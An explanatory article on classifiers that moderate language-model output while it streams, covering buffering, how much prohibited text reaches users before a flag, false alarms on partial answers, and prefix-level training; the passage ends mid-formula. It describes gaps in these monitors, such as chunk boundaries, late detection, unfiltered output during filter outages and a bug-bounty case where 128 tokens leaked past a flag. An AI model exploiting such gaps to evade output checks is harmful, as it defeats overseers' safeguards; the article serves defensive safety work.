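# Classifiers that check language-model output while it streams, and the problem of partial responses

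## What streaming output is and how it is moderated

Companies that offer language models to the public usually check what the models write with a program called an output classifier. The classifier, typically a model itself, gives a piece of text a numerical score for how likely it is to contain something the service prohibits. Most chat services stream their answers, which means they show the text while the model is still writing it. A classifier that runs during streaming has to score an unfinished answer, and the user may already have read the text by the time the score is ready. This matters most for the subjects that developers restrict most strictly, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

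### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A token for Anthropic's Claude models is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the program draws "all", it next runs the model on "So long and thanks for all".

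The part of an answer generated so far is called its prefix. Because the model samples at each step, two runs from the same prefix may finish the sentence differently, so a classifier cannot look up the finished text in advance.

The loop also takes time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) set their test chatbot to write 25 tokens per second. At that pace, an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 3,500 characters) takes 40 seconds, and few people would happily look at a blank screen for that long. Older research reviewed in the paper found that a delay of more than about 1 second interrupts a person's train of thought, and that attention drifts after about 10 seconds.

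Streaming shortens the time to first token, the interval between sending the prompt and seeing the first piece of the reply, but not the time the model takes to finish the reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses*, the company's servers by default finish the whole output before sending any of it. If a developer turns streaming on, the servers send small pieces as the model writes them. In the guide's example, a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists". *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that, with two commercial models, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. For the slowest replies, streaming did not always help. The gap should widen as answers get longer, because without streaming the reader has to wait for the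 whole answer.

It is less clear whether users want speed itself. Tan and colleagues made each of 240 participants wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token, and the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. But on a French government site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. They also found that the same stored text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when visitors watched it stream, and 29% when the site showed it all at once.

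So a service that held back every answer for a full check would probably get fewer follow-up questions, and its answers might look worse too. The second effect is a guess, because the French site's stored answers appeared in full within a fraction of a second, and no visitor in that comparison had first waited for a safety check.

### Input checks, output checks and the threshold

Moderation here means automatically checking text against a service's rules. Input moderation checks the user's prompt, and output moderation checks the model's answer. Both supplement training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes this layered approach as common across the industry.

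Checking only the prompt or only the answer leaves gaps. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, note that a model may produce harmful text even in reply to a harmless request. Of the 12,837 harmful answers in their dataset, 160 came from harmless prompts. They assembled the dataset partly with a model stripped of its safety training, so the ratio is not an estimate of how often this happens in a live service. Checking only the answer can also fail because a user can ask for it in a code that can't be understood without the prompt. So Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained their input classifier to block such requests.

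Many services use the same classifier to check prompts and answers, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026). An important difference is that the classifier receives a complete prompt but only part of a streamed answer at a time.

A classifier outputs a score. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of content, such as violence or advice on illegal acts, and a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category. To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold $\theta$ and treat text that scores above it as prohibited. The system that Sharma and colleagues describe computes a score after every token and ends the answer at the first $t$ for which $s_t > \theta$, where $s_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens.

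A low threshold catches more prohibited answers but also blocks more permitted ones. Li and colleagues would leave the choice to each provider, since a tutoring site and a chemistry service may reasonably want different settings. OpenAI warns developers that upgrades to its moderation model may require them to recalibrate any policy based on its scores, including thresholds. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions.

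### Counting the errors

Suppose a service tests its classifier on 10,000 answers, of which 100 are prohibited. The counts are invented.

| | Classifier flags the answer | Classifier passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of prohibited answers that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are prohibited: 80 of 278, or 29%. The F1 score combines the two, and *Text Classification* (2026), a university lecture, gives the formula:

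$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it comes to 0.42. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted answers that the classifier flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%.

The classifier in the table has a false-alarm rate of 2% but a precision of 29%, because there are so many permitted answers that even a small share of them outnumbers the prohibited ones. For the same reason, accuracy, the share of all answers that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide. The classifier's accuracy is 97.8%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

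Precision and F1 depend on the mix of prohibited and permitted answers in the test set. If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, is tested on 100 prohibited and 100 permitted answers, it raises 2 false alarms instead of 198, its precision rises to 98%, and its F1 rises to 0.88. Research datasets tend to be closer to this even mix. In Li and colleagues' collection, about 44% of the answers are harmful. If prohibited answers are rare on a live service, an F1 score from such a dataset is a poor guide to how many of the service's stops would be mistakes. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix, although they too can change when real prompts differ from the test prompts.

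Some papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding prohibited answers and for finding permitted ones. For the counts in the table, macro F1 is 0.71, which makes the classifier look much better than 0.42 does.

### CBRN and jailbreaks

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Developers single out CBRN weapons because a model might let non-experts do what otherwise takes an expert, an effect called uplift. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes how much models raise the real-world risk as substantially uncertain, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

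A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting method that gets harmful information out of a model despite its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that a non-expert with a complicated project would need reliable, detailed answers to many separate questions, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice would help them little.

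### Two separate problems

OpenAI warns in its developer guide that streaming makes moderation harder, because "partial completions may be more difficult to evaluate", and that this may affect which uses it approves. The warning appears under the heading "Moderation risk" and includes no figures. It concerns the problem that a prefix may not contain enough to judge. A separate problem is that a service cannot take back text it has already shown.

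In an invented example, a reading app lets people discuss a detective novel, and the only thing it prohibits is revealing the culprit. A user asks why the ending works so well, and the model writes, "The murderer is the gardener, whom the author hides in plain sight from the first page."

When a streamed answer has reached only "The murderer is the", it has broken no rule, and it could continue acceptably with "last person most readers suspect". It could also continue in a way that breaks the rule, so a classifier that must decide at this point whether the full answer will break it can only estimate.

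Suppose the app has a perfect judge of prefixes, one that is right at every token about whether the text so far has revealed the culprit. It passes "The murderer is the" and flags "gardener", which is the onset, the first point at which the answer's content is prohibited. The app ends the answer there, but it has been sending each token to the screen as it came, so the user has already read "gardener". The stop withholds only a remark about the first page, which didn't need to be suppressed.

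A better judge would not have helped, because this one made no mistake. A table of counts like the one above would even list the answer as a success, since it was prohibited and flagged. Recall, precision and F1 measure whether a classifier caught an answer, but not how much of the prohibited text the user had received by then. That amount, the exposure, must be measured separately. How much it matters depends on how the prohibited content is distributed through the text. If the content is a culprit's name, a single token reveals all of it, but the first token of a long set of instructions reveals almost nothing.

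The second problem can occur without the first. When a developer requests moderation scores for a streamed answer, OpenAI delivers them only once the full output is available. The classifier therefore judges the complete text, but the user has also received all of it by the time the scores arrive.

Li and colleagues describe systems that withdraw an answer after a late detection, and count the text shown before the withdrawal as a leak. Deletion may spare a casual reader some of the text, but it doesn't stop someone from copying it or recording the screen beforehand, and a developer's program that receives the stream directly already has the text in memory. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* includes a fragment of text next to the notice that a classifier has ended the answer. Such a fragment is a partial response, an answer that is cut off midway but leaves the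 user with the part already shown.

OpenAI's documentation for Guardrails, its toolkit of checks for developers, acknowledges a trade-off between speed and safety. *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming on, "Violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". A user can save that content even if it appears only briefly. With streaming off, the user waits until every check has finished. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters.

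The reading app could keep "gardener" off the screen in two ways. It could use buffering, holding each token on the server until the classifier has approved it, which adds a short delay for the user. Or it could keep sending tokens immediately but end the answer at "The murderer is the", because a name seems likely to follow. This would also cut off every answer that would have continued with "last person most readers suspect". Acting earlier lets less prohibited text through, but it also gives the classifier less text to judge.

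## When text is released and when it is checked

Besides buffering, a service can check only the finished answer, check while the user is reading, or show everything and take it back later. To compare these arrangements, suppose a model generates a 1,000-token answer at 80 tokens per second, which takes 12.5 seconds. The first 120 tokens are harmless and the rest are prohibited. The classifier needs 30 tokens of the prohibited part to detect it, so it can flag the answer after 150 tokens. Each check takes 0.25 seconds.

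### Checking the finished answer

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes the whole answer on the server, the classifier scores it once, and the server sends either the answer or a refusal. The user in the example waits 12.75 seconds before seeing anything. Prohibited text reaches the user only if the classifier misses it, which is less likely here because the classifier can read the whole answer.

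NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a language model, checks the whole answer before releasing any of it unless the developer turns streaming on. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges that this adds latency, especially for long answers. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for developers using OpenAI's models, runs Microsoft's filters on the answers. Without streaming, the developer normally receives no text if the filter flags an answer, but Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that part of a longer answer can be returned in rare cases.

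The server also wastes computation. In the example, the model writes 850 more tokens after the classifier could have flagged the answer, and the server then discards them all.

### Holding back chunks

A service that uses buffering collects tokens on the server until they fill a chunk of a certain size. The classifier checks the chunk, the server releases it if it passes, and the next chunk starts to fill. Before seeing any text, the user waits for the first chunk and its check rather than the whole answer.

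By default, Azure checks streamed text before releasing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* says that text arrives in "content chunks" instead of token by token, and that the service sends an error in place of any chunk that violates the policy. Amazon Bedrock does much the same by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode and says it adds some latency.

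Larger chunks make the user wait longer. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or roughly 14 tokens. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens for NeMo Guardrails. At 80 tokens per second, the smaller chunk fills in less than 0.2 seconds and the larger one in 2.5 seconds. Users notice large chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page, describes streaming from Azure as slow and "in big chunks". Some users reported fixing this by switching off the buffering, so at least some developers have given up the earlier check to get smoother text.

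Small chunks give the classifier little to read. NeMo Guardrails compensates by adding the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk to each check, so with the default settings the classifier reads up to 250 tokens at a time. NVIDIA warns that 128-token chunks shorten the wait but may cause the classifier to miss violations that run across several chunks. Even with the larger default chunks, the classifier would never see all of a prohibited 600-token explanation at once.

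Prohibited text can leak even when the server holds back chunks, although Microsoft describes the released text as "fully vetted". Suppose the service in the example uses chunks of 200 tokens, and the prohibited part starts after token 180 instead of token 120. The first chunk then contains 20 prohibited tokens, which is too few for this classifier to recognise, so the server releases it. The second check catches the prohibited part, but the user already has those 20 tokens.

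### Checking while the user reads

The server can also send each token immediately, pass a copy to the classifier, and end the answer if the classifier flags it. This adds no delay, but the user receives everything the model writes before the server ends the answer. In the original example, the classifier flags the answer after reading 150 tokens. The model writes another 20 tokens during the 0.25-second check, so the user receives 170 tokens, 50 of which are prohibited.

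Azure offers this as an option called the Asynchronous Filter. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. That is around 285 tokens at 3.5 characters per token, or 3.6 seconds of text at the speed in the example. In a sample from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words go out one token at a time, and then the service flags protected material between characters 65 and 1,056.

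Microsoft first offered the option as a preview to customers it had approved for modified filtering. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists the option as available to all customers. It suggests using this option for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

Bedrock has an asynchronous mode too. Once it finds inappropriate content, it blocks the chunks that follow, but the user keeps the earlier ones. AWS warns that this mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the service would have to replace details such as phone numbers before sending them.

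Once a developer turns streaming on in NeMo Guardrails, the user by default receives each chunk before the check runs. The developer can change this with the `stream_first` setting. With the default chunk of 200 tokens, the user in the example would receive at least 80 prohibited tokens. A developer who moves from Azure or Bedrock to NeMo Guardrails and keeps the streaming defaults therefore switches from checking text before users see it to checking it afterward.

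### Showing first and withdrawing later

In the last arrangement, the app shows the answer as it arrives and removes it from the screen if the classifier later flags it. Again, the check adds no delay for the user. If the classifier runs only after the answer is complete, all 880 prohibited tokens in the example reach the user, and the first of them stay on the screen for about 11 seconds.

Microsoft advises developers who use its Asynchronous Filter to combine it with withdrawal. The service reports how many characters it has fully checked, and when a late flag arrives, the developer's app is supposed to remove the text it has already displayed. NVIDIA also leaves the handling of displayed text to the developer. Its toolkit sends an error message, and the developer has to decide what the calling program should do about text the user may already have.

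Withdrawing text shortens the time it is visible but doesn't reduce exposure. It can help a user who never wanted the text, such as a customer who asks a shop's chatbot a question and gets an insult back. It does very little against someone who wants the text and saves it before it disappears, and this is the kind of user that concerns the service when the text contains weapons information.

### How many tokens get out

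For a service that checks continuously, a short formula gives the exposure in tokens:

$$E = \max\bigl(0,\ (f - o) + v\,d - b\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is the onset, $f$ is the position at which the classifier can flag the answer, $v$ is the speed at which the model writes, $d$ is the delay between the model writing token $f$ and the server acting on the flag, and $b$ is the number of tokens the server holds back. The $\max$ is there because exposure can't be negative.

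In the example, the onset is at token 120, with the prohibited text starting right after it, and the flag is at token 150. The speed is 80 tokens per second and the delay is 0.25 seconds. Without a buffer the exposure is

$$(150 - 120) + 80 \times 0.25 - 0 = 50 \text{ tokens}.$$

With a buffer of 50 tokens it is zero. The model takes $50/80 = 0.625$ seconds to write 50 tokens, so the first text appears about 0.6 seconds later than it would without the buffer, and the rest follows at the normal speed. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real service.

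The buffer works because the classifier can check later tokens before the server releases earlier ones. When the server releases a token, the model has already written 50 more, and the classifier has checked 30 of those. In the example, the classifier needs exactly 30 tokens to recognise the prohibited part.

A faster model exposes more text, because it writes more during the check, and so it needs a larger buffer. But it also fills the buffer sooner. The wait for a buffer that is just large enough is $(f-o)/v + d$, which gets shorter as the speed goes up:

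| Tokens per second | Tokens exposed without a buffer | Wait with a buffer that is just large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 1.5 seconds |
| 80 | 50 | 0.6 seconds |
| 320 | 110 | 0.3 seconds |

In practice, nobody knows $f - o$ in advance, because it depends on the classifier and the particular answer. If the classifier needed 200 tokens of prohibited text instead of 30, the same 50-token buffer would let 170 of them through. Even an instant check would reduce that by only 20 tokens. If the classifier never flags the answer, the formula has no $f$, and the user receives all of the prohibited text whatever the buffer size.

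Checking in chunks adds a further delay, because the classifier can't flag anything until the chunk is full. In the example, a service with 200-token chunks couldn't flag the answer before token 200, although the evidence appeared by token 150.

### SentGuard

A buffer with a fixed number of tokens will often end in the middle of a sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases text one sentence at a time instead. The server collects tokens until it reaches punctuation that ends a sentence. A classifier then reads the user's prompt and the whole answer up to that point, while the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The server releases the checked sentence only if the classifier passes the text. The user stays about one sentence behind the model.

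Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one avoids most of the delay. Yu and colleagues estimated this by replaying stored answers in a simulation. The answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, so a "sentence" is about 10 tokens long, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. If the model paused for every check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. With the overlap, only the last check adds delay, as long as writing a sentence takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens per second, a sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the added delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes sentences faster than the classifier can check them, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

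These figures measure how much later the answer finishes. The user also sees nothing until the model has written the first sentence, which takes a fraction of a second for 10 tokens. Checks on much longer answers might take more than 36 milliseconds, because the classifier rereads the answer from the beginning each time.

The paper compares SentGuard with seven other models on five test collections. On average, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of the unsafe answers within their first two sentences. Depending on the collection, it had processed between 5% and 27% of an unsafe answer's tokens when it first flagged the answer, so stopping there avoided generating most of the text.

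The drawback is false alarms. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as a false alarm if the classifier flags any sentence in it, which is the right way to count when a single flag ends the answer. By this measure, the false-alarm rate averaged 7.41% and ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the collections. At the average rate, 734 of the 9,900 permitted answers in the earlier table would be wrongly stopped, instead of 198. The rate on a live service could well be lower, because some of the test collections include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

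The 90.5% counts sentences from the start of the answer, not from where the unsafe content begins, so it also doesn't measure exposure. On StreamSafe, the dataset that Yu and colleagues built for the project, SentGuard flagged 55% of the unsafe answers at the first sentence and 90% by the second. For the 35% flagged at the second sentence, the server would already have released the first, so prohibited text would have reached the user only if that first sentence contained it.

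SentGuard removes the exposure from the checking delay, $v\,d$, because it releases each sentence only after checking it. It can't remove all the exposure from late recognition, $f - o$. If the classifier needs three sentences to recognise a prohibited explanation, the user will have read the first two.

### A flag that did not stop the answer

All of this assumes that the server stops sending text when the classifier flags an answer. In a bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks in a model guarded by classifiers. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced the problem to an implementation error rather than the classifier. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content.

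At 3.5 characters per token, 128 tokens come to about 450 characters, or a short paragraph. In the worked example, an error of this size would raise the exposure from 50 tokens to as many as 178. The extra tokens would probably matter, since they come just after the answer becomes recognisably prohibited.

A classifier's correct verdict gives no protection until the server enforces it. A test that only compared the classifier's scores with the right labels could not have found this error, because the server mishandled the scores. The testers found it because they were using the complete system and could report the text they received. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should test the software that deploys a classifier as well as the classifier.

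The software also has to handle cases where no verdict arrives. If Azure's filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the service sends the answer unfiltered. Microsoft tells developers to check the response for an error message that indicates the filters did not run.

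## Why incomplete text is harder to judge

The worked example has so far assumed that the classifier recognises prohibited text after 30 tokens and never flags a permitted answer. Real classifiers often do worse on both counts when they read unfinished text. One reason is that an unfinished answer can still end up either permitted or prohibited. Another is that many classifiers were trained on finished answers. Checking an answer hundreds of times also gives a classifier hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

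### The same opening can lead to different answers

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of an answer that opens "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Like "The murderer is the" in the reading app, this opening could continue in different ways, here as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

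Suppose that 1,000 answers to the same prompt share a prefix, and that 100 of them turn out harmful. At the end of the prefix, the classifier has the same input in all 1,000 cases, so it has to give them all the same score $s$. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a permitted one as 0, the average squared error of that score is

$$0.1\,(1-s)^2 + 0.9\,s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.1$. The best possible score is therefore a probability of 10%. A better classifier couldn't improve on it, because the text that would separate the 100 answers from the other 900 doesn't exist yet.

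A threshold can only stop all of these answers or none of them. Stopping them all catches 100 harmful answers and causes 900 false alarms. If this were the only chance to act, stopping them would make sense only for operators who consider a missed harmful answer more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

But the classifier can wait for more text. Suppose that 20 tokens later, 150 of the 1,000 answers have begun to list steps, and 90 of those will turn out harmful, compared with 10 of the other 850. The best scores are now 60% for the 150 answers and about 1% for the rest. Stopping the 150 catches 90 harmful answers with only 60 false alarms. However, waiting lets through any prohibited text in those 20 tokens, and 10 harmful answers have still not been caught.

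*Predict, Don't React* expresses the best score as a formula:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,O(x,\ y_{\le t},\ \text{rest of the answer})\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix after $t$ tokens, $O$ is the score that a judge would give the finished answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the answer might plausibly continue. The best score therefore depends on the model writing the answer as well as on the text. If one model nearly always follows a suspicious opening with a refusal and another rarely does, the same prefix deserves a lower score when the first model writes it.

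Knowing the prompt makes a partial response easier to judge. Lenin and colleagues note that whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. But a harmful prompt isn't enough to classify the response as harmful. In Li and colleagues' dataset, about a third of the answers to harmful prompts (6,091 of 18,768) were harmless.

A single word can also mislead a classifier. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stops an answer at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", although the answer is about preventing overdoses.

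Some test results suggest that evidence of harm can take several sentences to build up. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judge the answers in their StreamSafe collection one sentence at a time. It flagged 19% of the harmful answers at the first sentence, 31% by the second and 89% by the sixth. Its F1 on the finished answers was 95.8%, so it could recognise most of the harmful content once it had the whole text. The delay probably has other causes besides ambiguity. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its reply, and the harmful part of some answers may start late.

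### Classifiers trained on finished text

A full-text classifier, trained on finished answers, can also misjudge a prefix that a classifier trained on prefixes would judge correctly. Suppose a user asks how to recognise a phishing email, and the answer opens with a complete example. If the answer ended there, it would be a phishing email, and the classifier would be right to flag it. Training on finished answers doesn't teach the classifier to allow for an explanation that is still to come. A streaming classifier, trained on prefixes, can learn that an explanation often follows such examples.

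Li and colleagues call this a gap between training and inference, or between what the classifier learned from and what it judges in use. To measure the effect, they trained four classifiers on finished answers. One was based on ModernBERT, a small text-reading model, and the others on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. Each classifier then judged the same test answers in two ways. With finished text, it read the whole answer and gave one verdict. With growing text, it gave a new score after every token, as if the text so far were the whole answer.

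The researchers turned the scores on growing text into one verdict by counting the tokens at which the score passed a threshold. They treated the answer as harmful once the count reached a set number. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and counts from 1 to 10, and kept the combination with the best macro F1.

On growing text, the macro F1 of the largest classifier, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The whole loss came from false alarms. Recall on benign answers, the share of permitted answers that the classifier correctly let through, fell from 93.29% to 63.18%, while recall on harmful answers rose from 92.28% to 98.44%.

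The test set was a tenth of the dataset, or about 1,620 permitted and 1,280 harmful answers. If the classifier had checked these answers as they streamed, rather than once they were complete, it would have stopped roughly 600 permitted answers instead of 110 and missed about 20 harmful ones instead of 100.

The table gives the error rates for all four classifiers, with the figure for finished text before the figure for growing text.

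| Classifier | False alarms | Missed harmful answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 3.1% → 9.3% | 4.1% → 3.5% | 96.44 → 93.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% → 12.4% | 5.5% → 9.4% | 95.74 → 88.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% → 20.8% | 1.7% → 1.3% | 98.19 → 87.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% → 36.8% | 7.7% → 1.6% | 92.75 → 78.60 |

False alarms at least tripled for every classifier. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B also missed more harmful answers. A classifier can miss more of them because the rule for growing text requires several high scores, and an answer that looks harmful only in its last few words may end before there are enough.

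Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, the larger ones raised more false alarms on growing text. This is weak evidence that size itself causes more false alarms, because there is only one result per size and the 7B classifier was already the worst of the four on finished text.

The rule that produced these figures was lenient. The best threshold was 0.9 for all four classifiers, and the best count was 10 for all but Qwen2.5-0.5B, which used 5. A service that ended the answer at the first flagged token would have raised more false alarms than the table shows. But 0.9 and 10 were the highest values Li and colleagues tried, so a more lenient rule might have done better.

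The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training. The permitted answers in the dataset average about 216 words, so the classifier had more than 200 chances to raise a false alarm on each one when judging growing text, compared with one chance when judging finished text. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B version of Li and colleagues' own classifier, which they trained to judge prefixes, also scores every token and let through 97.72% of the permitted answers.

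Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with far fewer checks per answer. They ran four open full-text classifiers on StreamSafe, checking after each sentence instead of each token. Each classifier had an F1 above 90% on the finished answers, but flagged between 27% and 59% of the safe answers at least once. StreamSafe may be an unusually hard case, because the same classifiers flagged only 8% to 15% of the safe answers in another collection, WildGuardTest.

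Training on finished text may also delay the detection of harmful answers. When Yu and colleagues trained a version of SentGuard on finished answers only, it first flagged the harmful answers in WildGuardTest at sentence 8.87 on average. With prefixes added to the training, the average fell to 2.58. They argue that the improvement wasn't just the effect of a lower threshold, because the version trained with prefixes still detected more at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at every sentence, so the argument is not conclusive. False-alarm rates for both versions would make the comparison more convincing.

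### One flag is enough

When a classifier reads a finished answer, later text can outweigh a suspicious passage near the start. In a streamed answer, a flag on that passage stops the answer before the later text appears. A streamed answer therefore has to pass every check to be completed.

If each check has a probability $p$ of wrongly flagging a permitted answer, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

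$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a classifier checks every token and wrongly flags permitted text in 0.1% of checks, it would stop about 39% of permitted 500-token answers, since $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$ when errors are independent. Reducing that to 2% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 25,000 checks.

The more checks a classifier makes on an answer, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. At the same 0.1% error rate, 16 checks, one for each sentence of a short answer, would produce false alarms in 1.6% of answers, and 2,000 checks would produce them in 86%. So a false-alarm rate measured on short test answers may underestimate the rate for a service whose answers are long.

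In practice, the errors aren't independent. The prefix after 301 tokens contains the whole prefix after 300, and one more token rarely changes the meaning much. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a streaming classifier for models that handle images as well as text, notes that risks usually show up across phrases or passages rather than in isolated tokens. Its classifier bases each score on all the input it has processed so far. If a misleading phrase pushes the score over the threshold at one token, the score will probably stay high for the next few.

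This clustering reduces the number of answers that the errors affect. Suppose a service lets 1,000 permitted answers of 500 tokens each run to completion, so that every error is counted. At an error rate of 0.1%, the classifier wrongly flags about 500 tokens in total. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 390 different answers, but if they come in runs of 20 tokens, the 25 runs affect at most 25 answers, or 2.5%. The share of answers that a real classifier wrongly flags therefore depends on how long its runs are, and can't be calculated from the error rate per token alone.

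Lenin and colleagues warn that a single threshold "fires on isolated spikes". Smoothing the scores or requiring several flags can filter out these spikes, but helps less against a long run of errors. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B raised false alarms on 37% of permitted answers even though the verdict required ten flagged tokens, so isolated spikes were probably not its main problem.

Repeated checks also make harmful answers easier to catch, because the classifier has to recognise the harmful content in only one check. That would help explain why three of the four classifiers in the test missed fewer harmful answers but raised more false alarms when they checked the text as it grew.

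### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, because the score of a harmful answer tends to climb as the evidence builds up. Suppose that in the earlier example the score passes 0.7 after 30 prohibited tokens and 0.95 after 120. With a threshold of 0.7 and no buffer, the user receives 50 prohibited tokens, including the 20 that the model writes during the check. With a threshold of 0.95, the user receives 140. If another harmful answer's score peaks at 0.9, the classifier catches it at the lower threshold but misses it at the higher one.

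In *Predict, Don't React*, the streaming classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream missed more harmful answers under its loose setting, which lets borderline text pass, than under its strict setting, which treats such text as unsafe. Of 813 harmful answers, the version with 8 billion parameters missed 7.9% under the strict setting and 9.6% under the loose one, while the version with 4 billion missed 6.3% and 9.7%. Oddly, the loose setting didn't reduce false alarms on a separate set of permitted answers that resemble dangerous ones. For the larger version, they rose from 4.6% to 5.4%, a difference of only about three answers.

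Wang and colleagues argue that a streaming classifier makes two kinds of error because it judges incomplete answers. It stops sensitive but permitted text, which they call over-refusal, when the continuation would have been harmless. It also misses harmful text produced by jailbreaks, because the wording looks innocent without its full context. They propose having a second model predict how the answer will continue before the service stops it.

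Their results support the claim about over-refusal better than the claim about missed harm. They compared two versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, a streaming one and one that reads the prompt and the finished answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers, the average over-refusal rate was 28% with the streaming version and 17% with the full-text version. But jailbreaks succeeded less often against the streaming version, at 17% compared with 30%. The pattern was the same when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers. The two versions were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing text.

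Missing text can delay a classifier's flag, so the user may have read most of a harmful answer before the classifier has enough context to recognise it. But missing text can't explain why a classifier never flags a harmful answer. By the last token, the classifier has the whole answer, so a failure to flag it must have another cause, such as the classifier's training or size.

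## Training on one label for the whole response

Training a streaming classifier requires the least labeling work when it uses the same data as a full-text classifier, namely finished answers that are each labeled harmful or harmless. Annotators judge each answer once and don't have to mark where it becomes harmful. However, the classifier must learn to score every prefix, and the prefixes have no labels of their own. The simplest solution is to give each prefix the label of the finished answer. In the reading app, training would treat every prefix of "The murderer is the gardener" as prohibited, including "The".

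### Data from written rules

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier this way, mostly on model-written text. They began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing restricted content and similar content that is permitted, such as school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones, wrote questions about each category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. The answers didn't need separate labelling because the researchers had specified which kind the model should write. If the rules change, a developer can generate new data instead of relabelling the old.

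Another model removed accidental refusals from the data, because refusals labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques, and added harmless text from contractors.

### A score at every token

The classifier is a language model with an added linear value head. After each token, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. The value head multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a single number $z$, the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05.

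The classifier can store its calculations for earlier tokens, so at each step it processes only the newest one. SentGuard, by contrast, rereads the answer from the beginning after every sentence.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

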